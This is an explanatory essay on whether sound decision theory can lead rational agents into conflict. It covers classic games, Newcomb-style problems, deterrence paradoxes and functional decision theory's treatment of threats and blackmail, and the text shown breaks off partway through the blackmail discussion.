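# Can good decision theory lead to conflict? Threats, commitments and the limits of rational cooperation

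## The games and decision theories involved

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Game theory deals with cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. An old puzzle in both is why rational agents would fight when every side loses something by fighting. Suppose two parties want the same pie, worth 10 to either. Each has an even chance of winning it by force, and each loses 2 if they fight. Fighting is then worth 3 to each on average (half of 10, less 2), so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 3. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist for rival states under very broad conditions. He argued that essentially two things can stop rational leaders from settling: private information about strength and resolve, which each side has a motive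 to misrepresent, and being unable to promise credibly to uphold the bargain. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that agents with a good enough decision theory would overcome such obstacles, while others hold that the same theory can lead them to fight.

### Three games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best known game in this dispute. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. In the one-shot version, the two play once and never meet again, so neither can reward or punish the other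 later. The payoffs below come from Arbital, an online reference work. Higher numbers are better, and the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Game theorists therefore say that defection dominates cooperation. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

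Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of acts in which nobody could gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and mutual defection is the only outcome in this game that is not Pareto-optimal. A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be very unfair. When only one player defects, the payoffs are 3 and 0, but any other outcome would leave the defector worse off.

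In Chicken two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other by going straight on.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Dare | 4, 1 | −5, −5 |

Neither choice dominates. A driver does best to dare if the other swerves (4 rather than 3) and to swerve if the other dares (1 rather than −5). This gives two Nash equilibria, each with one driver daring and the other swerving. Both swerving is Pareto-optimal and gives both drivers the same payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 1 by daring.

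A driver's best choice therefore depends on the probability, q, that she assigns to the other driver daring. Swerving is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, and daring is worth 4(1 − q) − 5q, or 4 − 9q, so daring is better whenever q is below 1/7. If two drivers each put the other's chance of daring at one in ten, both will dare and crash, even though each has maximised expected value. There is also an equilibrium in which each driver dares at random with probability 1/7, and they crash on average once in 49 games. Schwarz adds that games of this kind seem to favour agents who do not maximise expected utility. If Bob is mad enough to go straight no matter what, and his opponent knows it, a rational opponent swerves and Bob wins.

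The Ultimatum Game has two moves. A proposer offers a responder some part of 10 dollars, in whole dollars. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; if the responder rejects, neither gets anything. An offer of 5 and an offer of 1 look like this, with the proposer's payoff first:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Offer 1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every division of the full 10 dollars is Pareto-optimal, and many different divisions can be equilibria. The proposer does best to offer 1 dollar if the responder's policy is to take any positive sum, and 5 if her policy is to reject anything under 5. In both cases, neither side gains by changing its policy alone. Game theorists often choose between such equilibria by backward induction, which means solving the game from its last move. A responder who cares only about money is better off accepting 1 dollar than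 rejecting it, so a proposer who foresees this offers no more. Decision theories differ on whether a rational responder could still hold out for 5.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a collective action problem. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection, so they agree on the goal, and the only obstacle is each player's incentive to defect. Chicken and the Ultimatum Game are bargaining problems. In each, several outcomes are better for both players than the disagreement point (what happens if they reach no agreement, such as a crash in Chicken or no money in the Ultimatum Game), but the players want different ones. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, describes collective action problems as posed by nature and bargaining problems as posed by other agents. Two prisoners can solve their problem by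 each making a verifiable promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, but a promise of that form does not settle which driver should swerve in Chicken.

The two kinds of game are not perfectly distinct. As DiGiovanni notes, the Prisoner's Dilemma also becomes a bargaining problem once the players can randomise together. A shared lottery with a one-in-four chance of 3, 0 and otherwise 2, 2 gives the row player 2.25 on average and the column player 1.5. Both still do better than the 1 each they get from mutual defection, but the row player now has a reason to bargain for the lottery instead of a certain 2, 2.

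### Newcomb's problem

How an agent should play these games depends on what counts as a consequence of her choice when someone else can predict it. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. The agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before she chooses, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predict that she will take it alone, and otherwise leaves it empty.

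| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The prediction has already been made, so her choice can't change it. If r is the probability that the million is already there, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000r and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000r + 1,000, so CDT recommends taking both whatever r is.

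Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen. She weights each result by its probability given the act, and taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right. Then:

- One box is worth 1,000,000p.
- Two boxes are worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which comes to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

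The two expected values are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance. *My Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same threshold. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two.

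Causal decision theorists accept the arithmetic but deny that it uses the right probabilities. They grant that one-boxers leave richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adds that they can also concede that an agent who sees the problem coming may have good reason to train herself to one-box beforehand, even though two-boxing remains the rational act once the boxes are on the table.

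Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. One member is functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has an accurate model of her reasoning, so the model's earlier output almost certainly matches whatever she concludes now. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that the problem rewards irrationality by saying that the predictor pays for a predictable act, however the agent arrives at it.

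The link between the agent and the predictor's model is an example of logical dependence, in which two choices go together because of similar reasoning or accurate prediction, and neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, barring a fault, though no signal passes between them. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model.

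Logical dependence changes the Prisoner's Dilemma when an agent plays against a psychological twin, someone who weighs the same considerations in the same way. Two CDT agents defect and get 1 each, since neither can causally affect the other's choice. Two FDT agents cooperate and get 2 each, because each decides as if choosing the outcome of the reasoning they share. EDT agents also cooperate, because each agent's cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate.

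The smoking lesion problem, which has no predictor, separates EDT from LDT. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. On the standard reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, though some refined versions of EDT avoid this conclusion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so it doesn't depend on what the agent decides.

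To compare her options, an FDT agent has to imagine her decision procedure giving a different output from the one it does give. The output of a procedure on a given input is fixed by logic, so she has to reason from a logical impossibility, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares, who invented FDT, call this its main drawback relative to CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

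### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem the agent cannot see whether the million is there. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) removes that uncertainty. Omega, a being who never lies and predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. The coin comes up tails, and Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given her 10,000 dollars, but only if she is someone who would have paid on tails. She knows all this, and she will never meet Omega again.

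Paying now loses 100 dollars and gains nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing was worth 0. Paying is therefore good *ex ante* (judged by what the agent believed when choosing a policy) but bad *ex post* (judged by how things turned out). An updateless agent pays, because she follows the policy that looked best beforehand even when a later observation makes another act look better. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse. A CDT agent who heard of the game in advance could still secure the 4,950 by signing a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if she failed to pay. The hard case is an agent who learns of the game only after the toss, when it is too late for such a contract to help.

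An updateless agent can still respond to what she sees, because her policy can prescribe one act on heads and another on tails. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, agents choose whole policies in this way. But she ranks the policies by a fixed set of beliefs, and her choice can depend heavily on what those beliefs are. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent's initial probability of meeting No-mega is s, and of meeting Omega 1 − s, then paying is worth 4,950(1 − s) and refusing is worth 10,000s. Paying is better only if s is below about 33%. Two updateless agents who start from different beliefs can therefore choose opposite policies without either making a mistake.

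### Threats, commitments and bargaining without contact

A threat is a conditional plan to harm another agent in a way that also harms oneself, adopted to change what the other does. An army that shoots deserters loses a soldier with every execution, but it shoots them to make the rest stand and fight. Writers disagree about where threats end and mere refusals to deal begin. Someone who makes a threat faces the problem that carrying it out may no longer serve any purpose when the time comes. Schwarz repeats a Cold War rumour that illustrates one way around this. Supposedly, the CIA leaked false reports that the American president was an alcoholic, and the KGB forged medical records to make Brezhnev look senile. Each wanted the other side to believe that its own leader would retaliate against a nuclear strike even with nothing left to gain.

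A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that others can learn of or predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* tells the story of Cortez, who burned his ships after landing in Mexico and made sure the Aztecs saw it. His men could no longer retreat, and the Aztecs, who concluded that he had good reason to be confident, withdrew into the hills. If he had burned the ships in secret, his men would have fought just as hard, but the Aztecs would have had no reason to withdraw.

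Acausal bargaining is bargaining between agents who cannot communicate and act only on their models of each other. Suppose two strangers in separate rooms each write down how much of 10 dollars they demand. Each gets what she wrote if the demands total 10 dollars or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Two people who think alike may both write 5. Someone who thinks the other is timid may write 7, but if both do so, they get nothing. The best choice depends heavily on whether the two decisions are logically dependent. If the strangers reason in the same way, one will write 7 only if the other does too. If they reason differently, 7 may be a reasonable gamble.

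### Four positions

One view is that a rational agent should sometimes make a threat and carry it out if it fails, even though by then doing so only makes her worse off. Yudkowsky, Soares and others disagree. They hold that agents with a good decision theory refuse to give in to threats, which leaves nobody a reason to make them, and that such agents reach fair deals with one another. Another view is that good decision theory leads agents to cooperate with those who have something to offer and gives them no reason to spare those who have nothing. DiGiovanni and others hold that two agents who choose well by their own standards can each commit to a demand before learning what the other has committed to, and so end up in a conflict that both would have made sacrifices to avoid.

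## The view that rational agents should sometimes threaten and carry it out

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) provided a basis for this view by arguing that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up some of his own options. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $15,000 to anyone else. Any price in between would suit both the buyer and the seller, so they could settle anywhere in that range. But suppose the buyer first signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, and shows the seller the contract. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can either accept $16,000 or sell to someone else for at most $15,000.

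In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) credits Schelling with the more general point that being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information may help someone deter another. A small country may keep out a large one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. The method is risky because both sides can use it. If a buyer commits to paying less than $19,000 and the seller has meanwhile bound herself to accept no less than that, there is no sale. Later writers call this danger a commitment race.

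### Threats in Nash's bargaining model

The mathematician John Nash formally modelled threats in bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each player first chooses a threat, then states a demand. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they asked for. If not, both threats take effect, so the threats determine the disagreement point. Nash argued that rational players will settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point.

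Two players divide a pie of 10, with x going to the first and 10 − x to the second. If failure to agree leaves both with nothing, the product of their gains is x(10 − x), which is highest at x = 5. If the first player can threaten an act that would leave her with −1 and the second player with −5, those payoffs become the disagreement point, and the product becomes (x + 1)(15 − x). This is highest at x = 7, so the split is 7 for the first player and 3 for the second. Their gains over the disagreement point are still equal, at 8 each, but the second player starts from a much lower payoff.

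For a pie of this kind, the first player's share is 5 plus half the difference between her disagreement payoff and the other player's. A threat therefore increases the threatener's share if carrying it out would hurt the other player more than the threatener.

| Disagreement point | Split |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| −1, −5 | 7, 3 |
| −6, −5 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| −6, −6 | 5, 5 |

In the last row both players have the same weapon, and each threatens to spend 1 to cost the other 5. They are back to an even split, but a breakdown would now cost each of them 6. (Some later bargaining solutions aim to remove the reward for threats altogether.)

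Nobody in the model ever carries out a threat, because the players know everything about each other and always reach an agreement. But Nash said explicitly that something must compel a player to carry out a threat that has failed, since she usually won't want to. Schelling's buyer was compelled by a contract. The philosophical dispute is about an agent who has no contract or machine to compel her and can only resolve to carry out her threat.

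### The paradoxes of deterrence

A hypothetical country faces an even chance of an attack that would cost it 10. Retaliation would repair none of the damage and would cost a further 2, for a total of 12. But if the country's neighbour knows that it will retaliate, the chance of attack falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A policy of never retaliating costs 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, and a policy of retaliating costs 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. The retaliation policy would be better as long as it kept the chance of attack below 5/12, or about 42%. Once an attack has happened, though, retaliating only raises the country's loss from 10 to 12.

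A bluff as convincing as a real intention would be better still, with an expected loss of only 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the neighbour sees through the bluff with probability d, the expected loss rises to 1 + 4d. Bluffing is therefore worse than a sincere threat when d is above 5%, and the puzzle arises only in those cases.

Game theorists have a standard reason for dismissing the threat. Suppose the neighbour gains 3 from an unanswered attack and loses 5 if the country retaliates. The neighbour's payoff is listed first.

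| | Policy: retaliate | Policy: never retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −5, −12 | 3, −10 |
| Hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria. In one, the country would retaliate and the neighbour holds back; in the other, the country would not retaliate and the neighbour attacks. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed that a rational solution must also satisfy what is called subgame perfection. It must be an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that begins at some later move, including parts the players never reach. After an attack the country does better not to retaliate, so the peaceful equilibrium is not subgame perfect, which leaves the one in which the neighbour attacks.

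Selten himself was uneasy about what this implies. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), he imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a possible competitor decides whether to open a shop, and the chain can respond to a new shop with a price war. A price war in the last town would deter nobody, because no competitors are left, so the chain will not fight there. Everyone can foresee that, so fighting in the nineteenth town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Selten thought the argument valid, but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight the early entrants anyway.

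Kavka approached deterrence from ethics. He described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if attacked, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people. The intention would very probably work, and the threatened harm is at most slightly greater than the harm it prevents. Kavka concluded that it is right for the nation to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. People usually judge an intention by the intended act, because an intention normally has no other important effects. A deterrent intention also changes what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the retaliation never takes place.

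Kavka also argued that an agent can rationally intend to do something only if she sees sufficient reason to do it. A rational and morally good agent sees conclusive reason against retaliating, so she can't form the intention just by deciding to. She would first have to change herself, for instance through re-education that made her vengeful. Theorists of conflict had already discussed handing control of the weapons to a machine or to someone known to want revenge. Kavka added the option of handing it to the defender's own future self, and drew the uncomfortable conclusion that it can be right for a good person to corrupt herself.

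### Does a rational policy make its acts rational?

David Gauthier, a philosopher who defended morality as a product of rational bargaining, thought such self-corruption was unnecessary. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh describes this as a challenge to the central dogma of instrumental rationality, that it is always rational to maximise one's own expected utility.

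In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) recalls the test he had used for failed threats. The agent asks whether she was right to make the threat, given what she knew at the time, and if she was, she carries it out. She may reconsider if circumstances are very different from those she envisaged, but the threat's failure alone does not count as such a difference. The country in the example always knew that there was a one-in-ten chance of attack. When the attack comes, the country learns only that a risk it had already allowed for has occurred, so it retaliates.

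Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with nearly all of Gauthier's analysis but rejected this step. He saw no inconsistency in praising the policy and condemning the act, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts and should be judged separately. He thought the agent in the paradoxical case should form the intention but should not retaliate, even though forming the intention may cause her to retaliate.

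Lewis also offered an argument on Gauthier's behalf. Agents who implant in themselves an intention to retaliate are implanting something that will motivate them to do it, and that looks like a desire. Retaliating would then satisfy a desire they now have, so it seems rational. Lewis replied that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it serves one artificially added desire and damages everything else the agent wants.

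Much of this depends on what it means to bind oneself. Brams and Kilgour object that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a precommitment guarantees that the threat will be carried out. With such a guarantee there is no puzzle, because the agent makes only one choice, to set up the device that carries out the threat, and that choice is plainly a good one. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes binding as an extra option, such as signing a contract, from binding as resolve, the strength of mind to follow a plan through. An agent who follows standard decision theory can use a contract, but resolve gains her nothing, because at each step she will do what then looks best, even if she had planned to do something else.

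Some defenders of standard decision theory don't think this is a fault. In an example Meacham discusses, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many smaller and smaller pieces and offering them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. Arntzenius and his colleagues blame this result on her inability to bind herself. Meacham thinks such a disaster can count against a decision theory even if it befalls only agents who cannot bind themselves. If he is right, Gauthier had good reason to look for a different theory, though it doesn't follow that his own is correct.

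Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tried to show that he had not. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide their dispositions from the other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone disposed to carry out his threats whatever the consequences. He aims to make the other his slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. Her only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, which is sensible because he has nothing to gain by threatening someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he tells her that he will blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

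If it is always rational to act on a rational disposition, she ought to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at one time accepted this. Parfit thought it plainly false. In his view, it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, but it is irrational for her to ignore this threat. When Gauthier required instead that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made her life go better, Parfit changed the story. In the new version, being a threat-ignorer saved her life some years ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach and will free her within minutes. The disposition has done her more good than harm overall, so the revised principle still implies that she should die rather than give up the coconut.

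He drew another example from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug is rational. But while insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning has no effect on the robber, who is already convinced, yet Gauthier's principle implies that it is rational because it comes from a useful disposition.

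Gauthier could still argue that people who believe his theory do better, since someone who thinks retaliation is irrational will find it hard to intend it. Parfit granted that this may be true. But the benefits of believing a theory of rationality are not evidence that it is true, and on this point Lewis and Parfit seem to be right. Both sides already agree that the policy was worth having, so Gauthier needs a further reason why its value should determine how to act once it has failed.

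### Failed threats and successful assurances

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats, though not about promises. He compared two stories about farmers. In one, a farmer whose crops ripen first wants his neighbour's help, and can get it only by sincerely assuring her that he will help with her harvest a week later. He is about to retire to Florida, so once she has helped him he gains nothing by returning the favour. In the other, the farmers share the upkeep of a lane. She proposes to stop contributing, because she knows he needs the lane and would rather maintain it alone than lose it. He threatens to let it fall apart if she stops.

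Gauthier's new test compares carrying out a commitment with never having made one. If the farmer returns his neighbour's help, he is better off than if he had given no assurance, since without it he would have harvested alone. It is therefore rational for him to keep his word, even though breaking it would leave him better off still. If the neighbour ignores his threat and he carries it out by letting the lane go, he is worse off than if he had never threatened her. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational, and a rational agent who foresees this cannot sincerely make the threat. The same is true of the country under attack, which loses 12 by retaliating and would have lost at most 10 if it had made no threat.

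The difference is that an agent has to honour an assurance after it has worked, but has to carry out a threat after it has failed. Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the test. An eccentric who is very good at reading intentions will pay someone a million dollars tonight if she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make her ill for a day. She keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink. Gauthier thought it was, because an agent who forms the intention and drinks is far better off than one who never forms it.

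In counterfactual mugging, someone might resolve before the coin toss to pay Omega $100 if the coin lands tails. If it does, paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had made no such resolution, so she should refuse by Gauthier's 1994 test, but by his 1984 test she should pay, as an updateless agent would.

Gauthier himself found a case that strains the contrast between threats and assurances. A farmer will get 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If they help each other, there is a 0.8 chance that he gets 8 and a 0.2 chance that he gets 0, and he will know which before his turn comes to help. Mutual help is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him in advance, so he would like to assure her that he will help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the assurance leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without giving it, so under the new test he should break it. Offering to help only if he is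 lucky wouldn't work either. The neighbour would get 10 with his help and 0 without it, so that offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, and she gets 9 by refusing to help him. The test thus rules out a useful assurance for the same reason that it rules out threats.

Gauthier's remedy was to judge whole policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may cost more than it brings in, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose that the country above expects ten confrontations, and expects to lose 50 without a policy of retaliation. If it adopts the policy and one threat fails, it loses 12 and is still much better off than without it, so retaliating is rational by Gauthier's test. It would still be rational with four failures, which would bring the loss to 48, but not with five, which would bring it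 to 60.

This brings back ordinary threats but excludes what Gauthier called apocalyptic ones, where a single failure would outweigh everything the policy could gain. Suppose that retaliating would bring the country's total loss to 1,000, and that the threat of it cut the chance of attack to one in a thousand. The expected loss over ten confrontations would be only 10, against 12 for the milder threat. But if deterrence failed even once, carrying out the threat would leave the country far worse off than the 50 it expected to lose without any policy. A rational agent could not carry out such a threat, so she could not sincerely make it. Gauthier accepted that a rational agent may therefore be unable to make the threat that would have served her best. He thought that no account of rationality could make an agent's choices best from every point in time.

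The asymmetry between threats and assurances holds for a single threat and an assurance with a guaranteed payoff, but it disappears when there is risk or repetition. Parfit's rescue case also shows a weakness in the appeal to policies. In the last of ten confrontations, a country would have to accept an extra loss of 2 because its policy had benefited it the previous nine times, even though it will keep those gains whatever it does.

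Gauthier ended with a broader doubt. He suggested that the rational response to threats may be a policy of resisting them. If so, threats might make no sense in a world of fully rational people and be useful only against people who are not fully rational.

### When both players reason as if they moved first

Policies of threatening face another problem when the other side has a policy too. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then follows it because she adopted it, even where she would choose differently if she started afresh. A resolute agent still needs a sound way of picking a plan, and which plan looks best at the outset depends on how she expects others to respond.

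Two agents can end up in conflict when each picks the plan that would do best if the other foresaw it and made the best reply. In the game of Chicken described earlier, this method favours daring, which would earn 4, over swerving, which would earn 1. If both drivers use it, both dare and crash.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, raised this case in a reply to McClennen. They agreed that the method is foolish, since each driver acts as if she were choosing first when neither is. They disagreed about whether standard game theory is committed to it. Game theorists often assume that an opponent will have foreseen whatever a rational player finally concludes, and McClennen thought this assumption leads to the crash.

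Gibbard replied that McClennen had confused two kinds of "if". A driver may reasonably believe that if she is in fact going to dare, the other driver expects it. It doesn't follow that if she were to dare, the other driver would have expected it. Daring may not be rational here, in which case he would have predicted something else. Gibbard compared this to a quiz in which someone who never gets sums wrong has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total. She knows that if she is in fact going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer. But that gives her no reason to mark $130, because the total is $125 whatever she writes.

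Gibbard attributed a different test to game theory, under which a plan passes if no other plan would do better against the best reply to it. Daring and swerving both pass, because each belongs to one of the game's two Nash equilibria. The theory therefore doesn't recommend that both drivers dare, but it also doesn't determine which driver should give way. To benefit from a policy of daring, a driver needs a reason to think the other will respond to her policy instead of settling on the same one. Schelling's buyer had such a reason, because the seller read his contract before committing to a price.

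## The view that a good decision theory refuses threats and reaches fair deals

Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that he invented timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, because he distrusted the standard game theory result that two perfectly rational players must defect against each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. On the standard analysis, they must defect even if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Yudkowsky suspected that two such players would find a way to do better. He recommends the same suspicion towards arguments that rational bargainers must race to commit first, with the winner taking 9 of the 10 dollars in the Ultimatum Game.

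Levinstein and Soares defended FDT in a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). In a draft of the paper, they trace FDT to Yudkowsky's theory and to the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. FDT's defenders hold that the reasoning that lets two similar agents cooperate also makes an agent a bad target for threats.

### The decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as a formula. Out of the acts available, an FDT agent picks the act a that gives the highest value of

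E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- V is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value.
- P stands for the agent's beliefs, as probabilities. They cover mathematics as well as physical facts, so P has a variable for the sum of 6288 and 1048, and another for what her own decision procedure outputs.
- G is a graph of what depends on what. Arrows run from a calculation to everything that would differ if the calculation came out differently, including other people's predictions of it.
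- x is what she has observed.
- FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her procedure, given those beliefs, that graph and those observations.
- do(… = a) is an operation taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. She sets the variable to a, recomputes whatever depends on it according to G, and leaves everything else alone.

The corresponding formula for CDT is E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). A CDT agent sets her physical act, traces only what that act causes, and treats her observations as settled. For EDT it is E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x), with no "do", because an EDT agent treats her act as one more piece of evidence. An FDT agent sets the output of her procedure, so accurate predictions of that output change with it. She uses her observations only as an input to the procedure, to identify which output she is deciding. She doesn't hold them fixed when she imagines deciding otherwise, because she might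 never have seen x if her procedure gave a different output for x.

Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for working out the graph G from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In their examples they draw the graph by hand.

One of these examples is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce this, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this beforehand, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and he leaves them to die. An FDT agent pays. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver errs equally often in both directions, an agent with a policy of paying loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for one with a policy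 of keeping the money.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million in the other box. Many philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares put little trust in intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told.

### The blackmail case

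A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can predict the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim receives a blackmail letter.

CDT and EDT agents compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, so they pay the $1,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she knows it is safe to blackmail them. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

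An FDT agent compares two outputs of her decision procedure. If it outputs "pay" on receiving a letter, the blackmailer predicts this, sends the letter and takes $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer predicts that and sends nothing. Refusing is better, so the agent refuses. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays but loses $1,000,000 if the victim doesn't, so she should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid.

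In his early work, Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it belongs to a policy worth adopting. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare the acts themselves, and claim that CDT compares them wrongly. A CDT agent who imagines refusing also imagines that the blackmailer has predicted payment, but a perfect predictor can't have predicted payment if the agent refuses. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what depends on the agent's choice, they have a reason for refusing that Gauthier lacked.

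If the blackmailer predicts imperfectly, an FDT agent can be blackmailed even though she would refuse to pay. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, and so blackmails her, with probability 0.0009. An FDT agent who gets the letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She still refuses and loses $1,000,000, because a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000.

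| Chance that a refuser is blackmailed | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |

(The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, which looks like a slip for 0.11%.)

FDT agents therefore don't refuse every threat. If the blackmailer always threatens agents who would pay, an FDT agent refuses only when the chance of the blackmailer mistakenly threatening a refuser, multiplied by the harm, is less than the demand. Small demands backed by large harms are therefore the hardest to refuse. If the blackmailer wanted $1 instead of $1,000, an FDT agent would refuse only if the blackmailer mistook fewer than one in a million refusers for payers.

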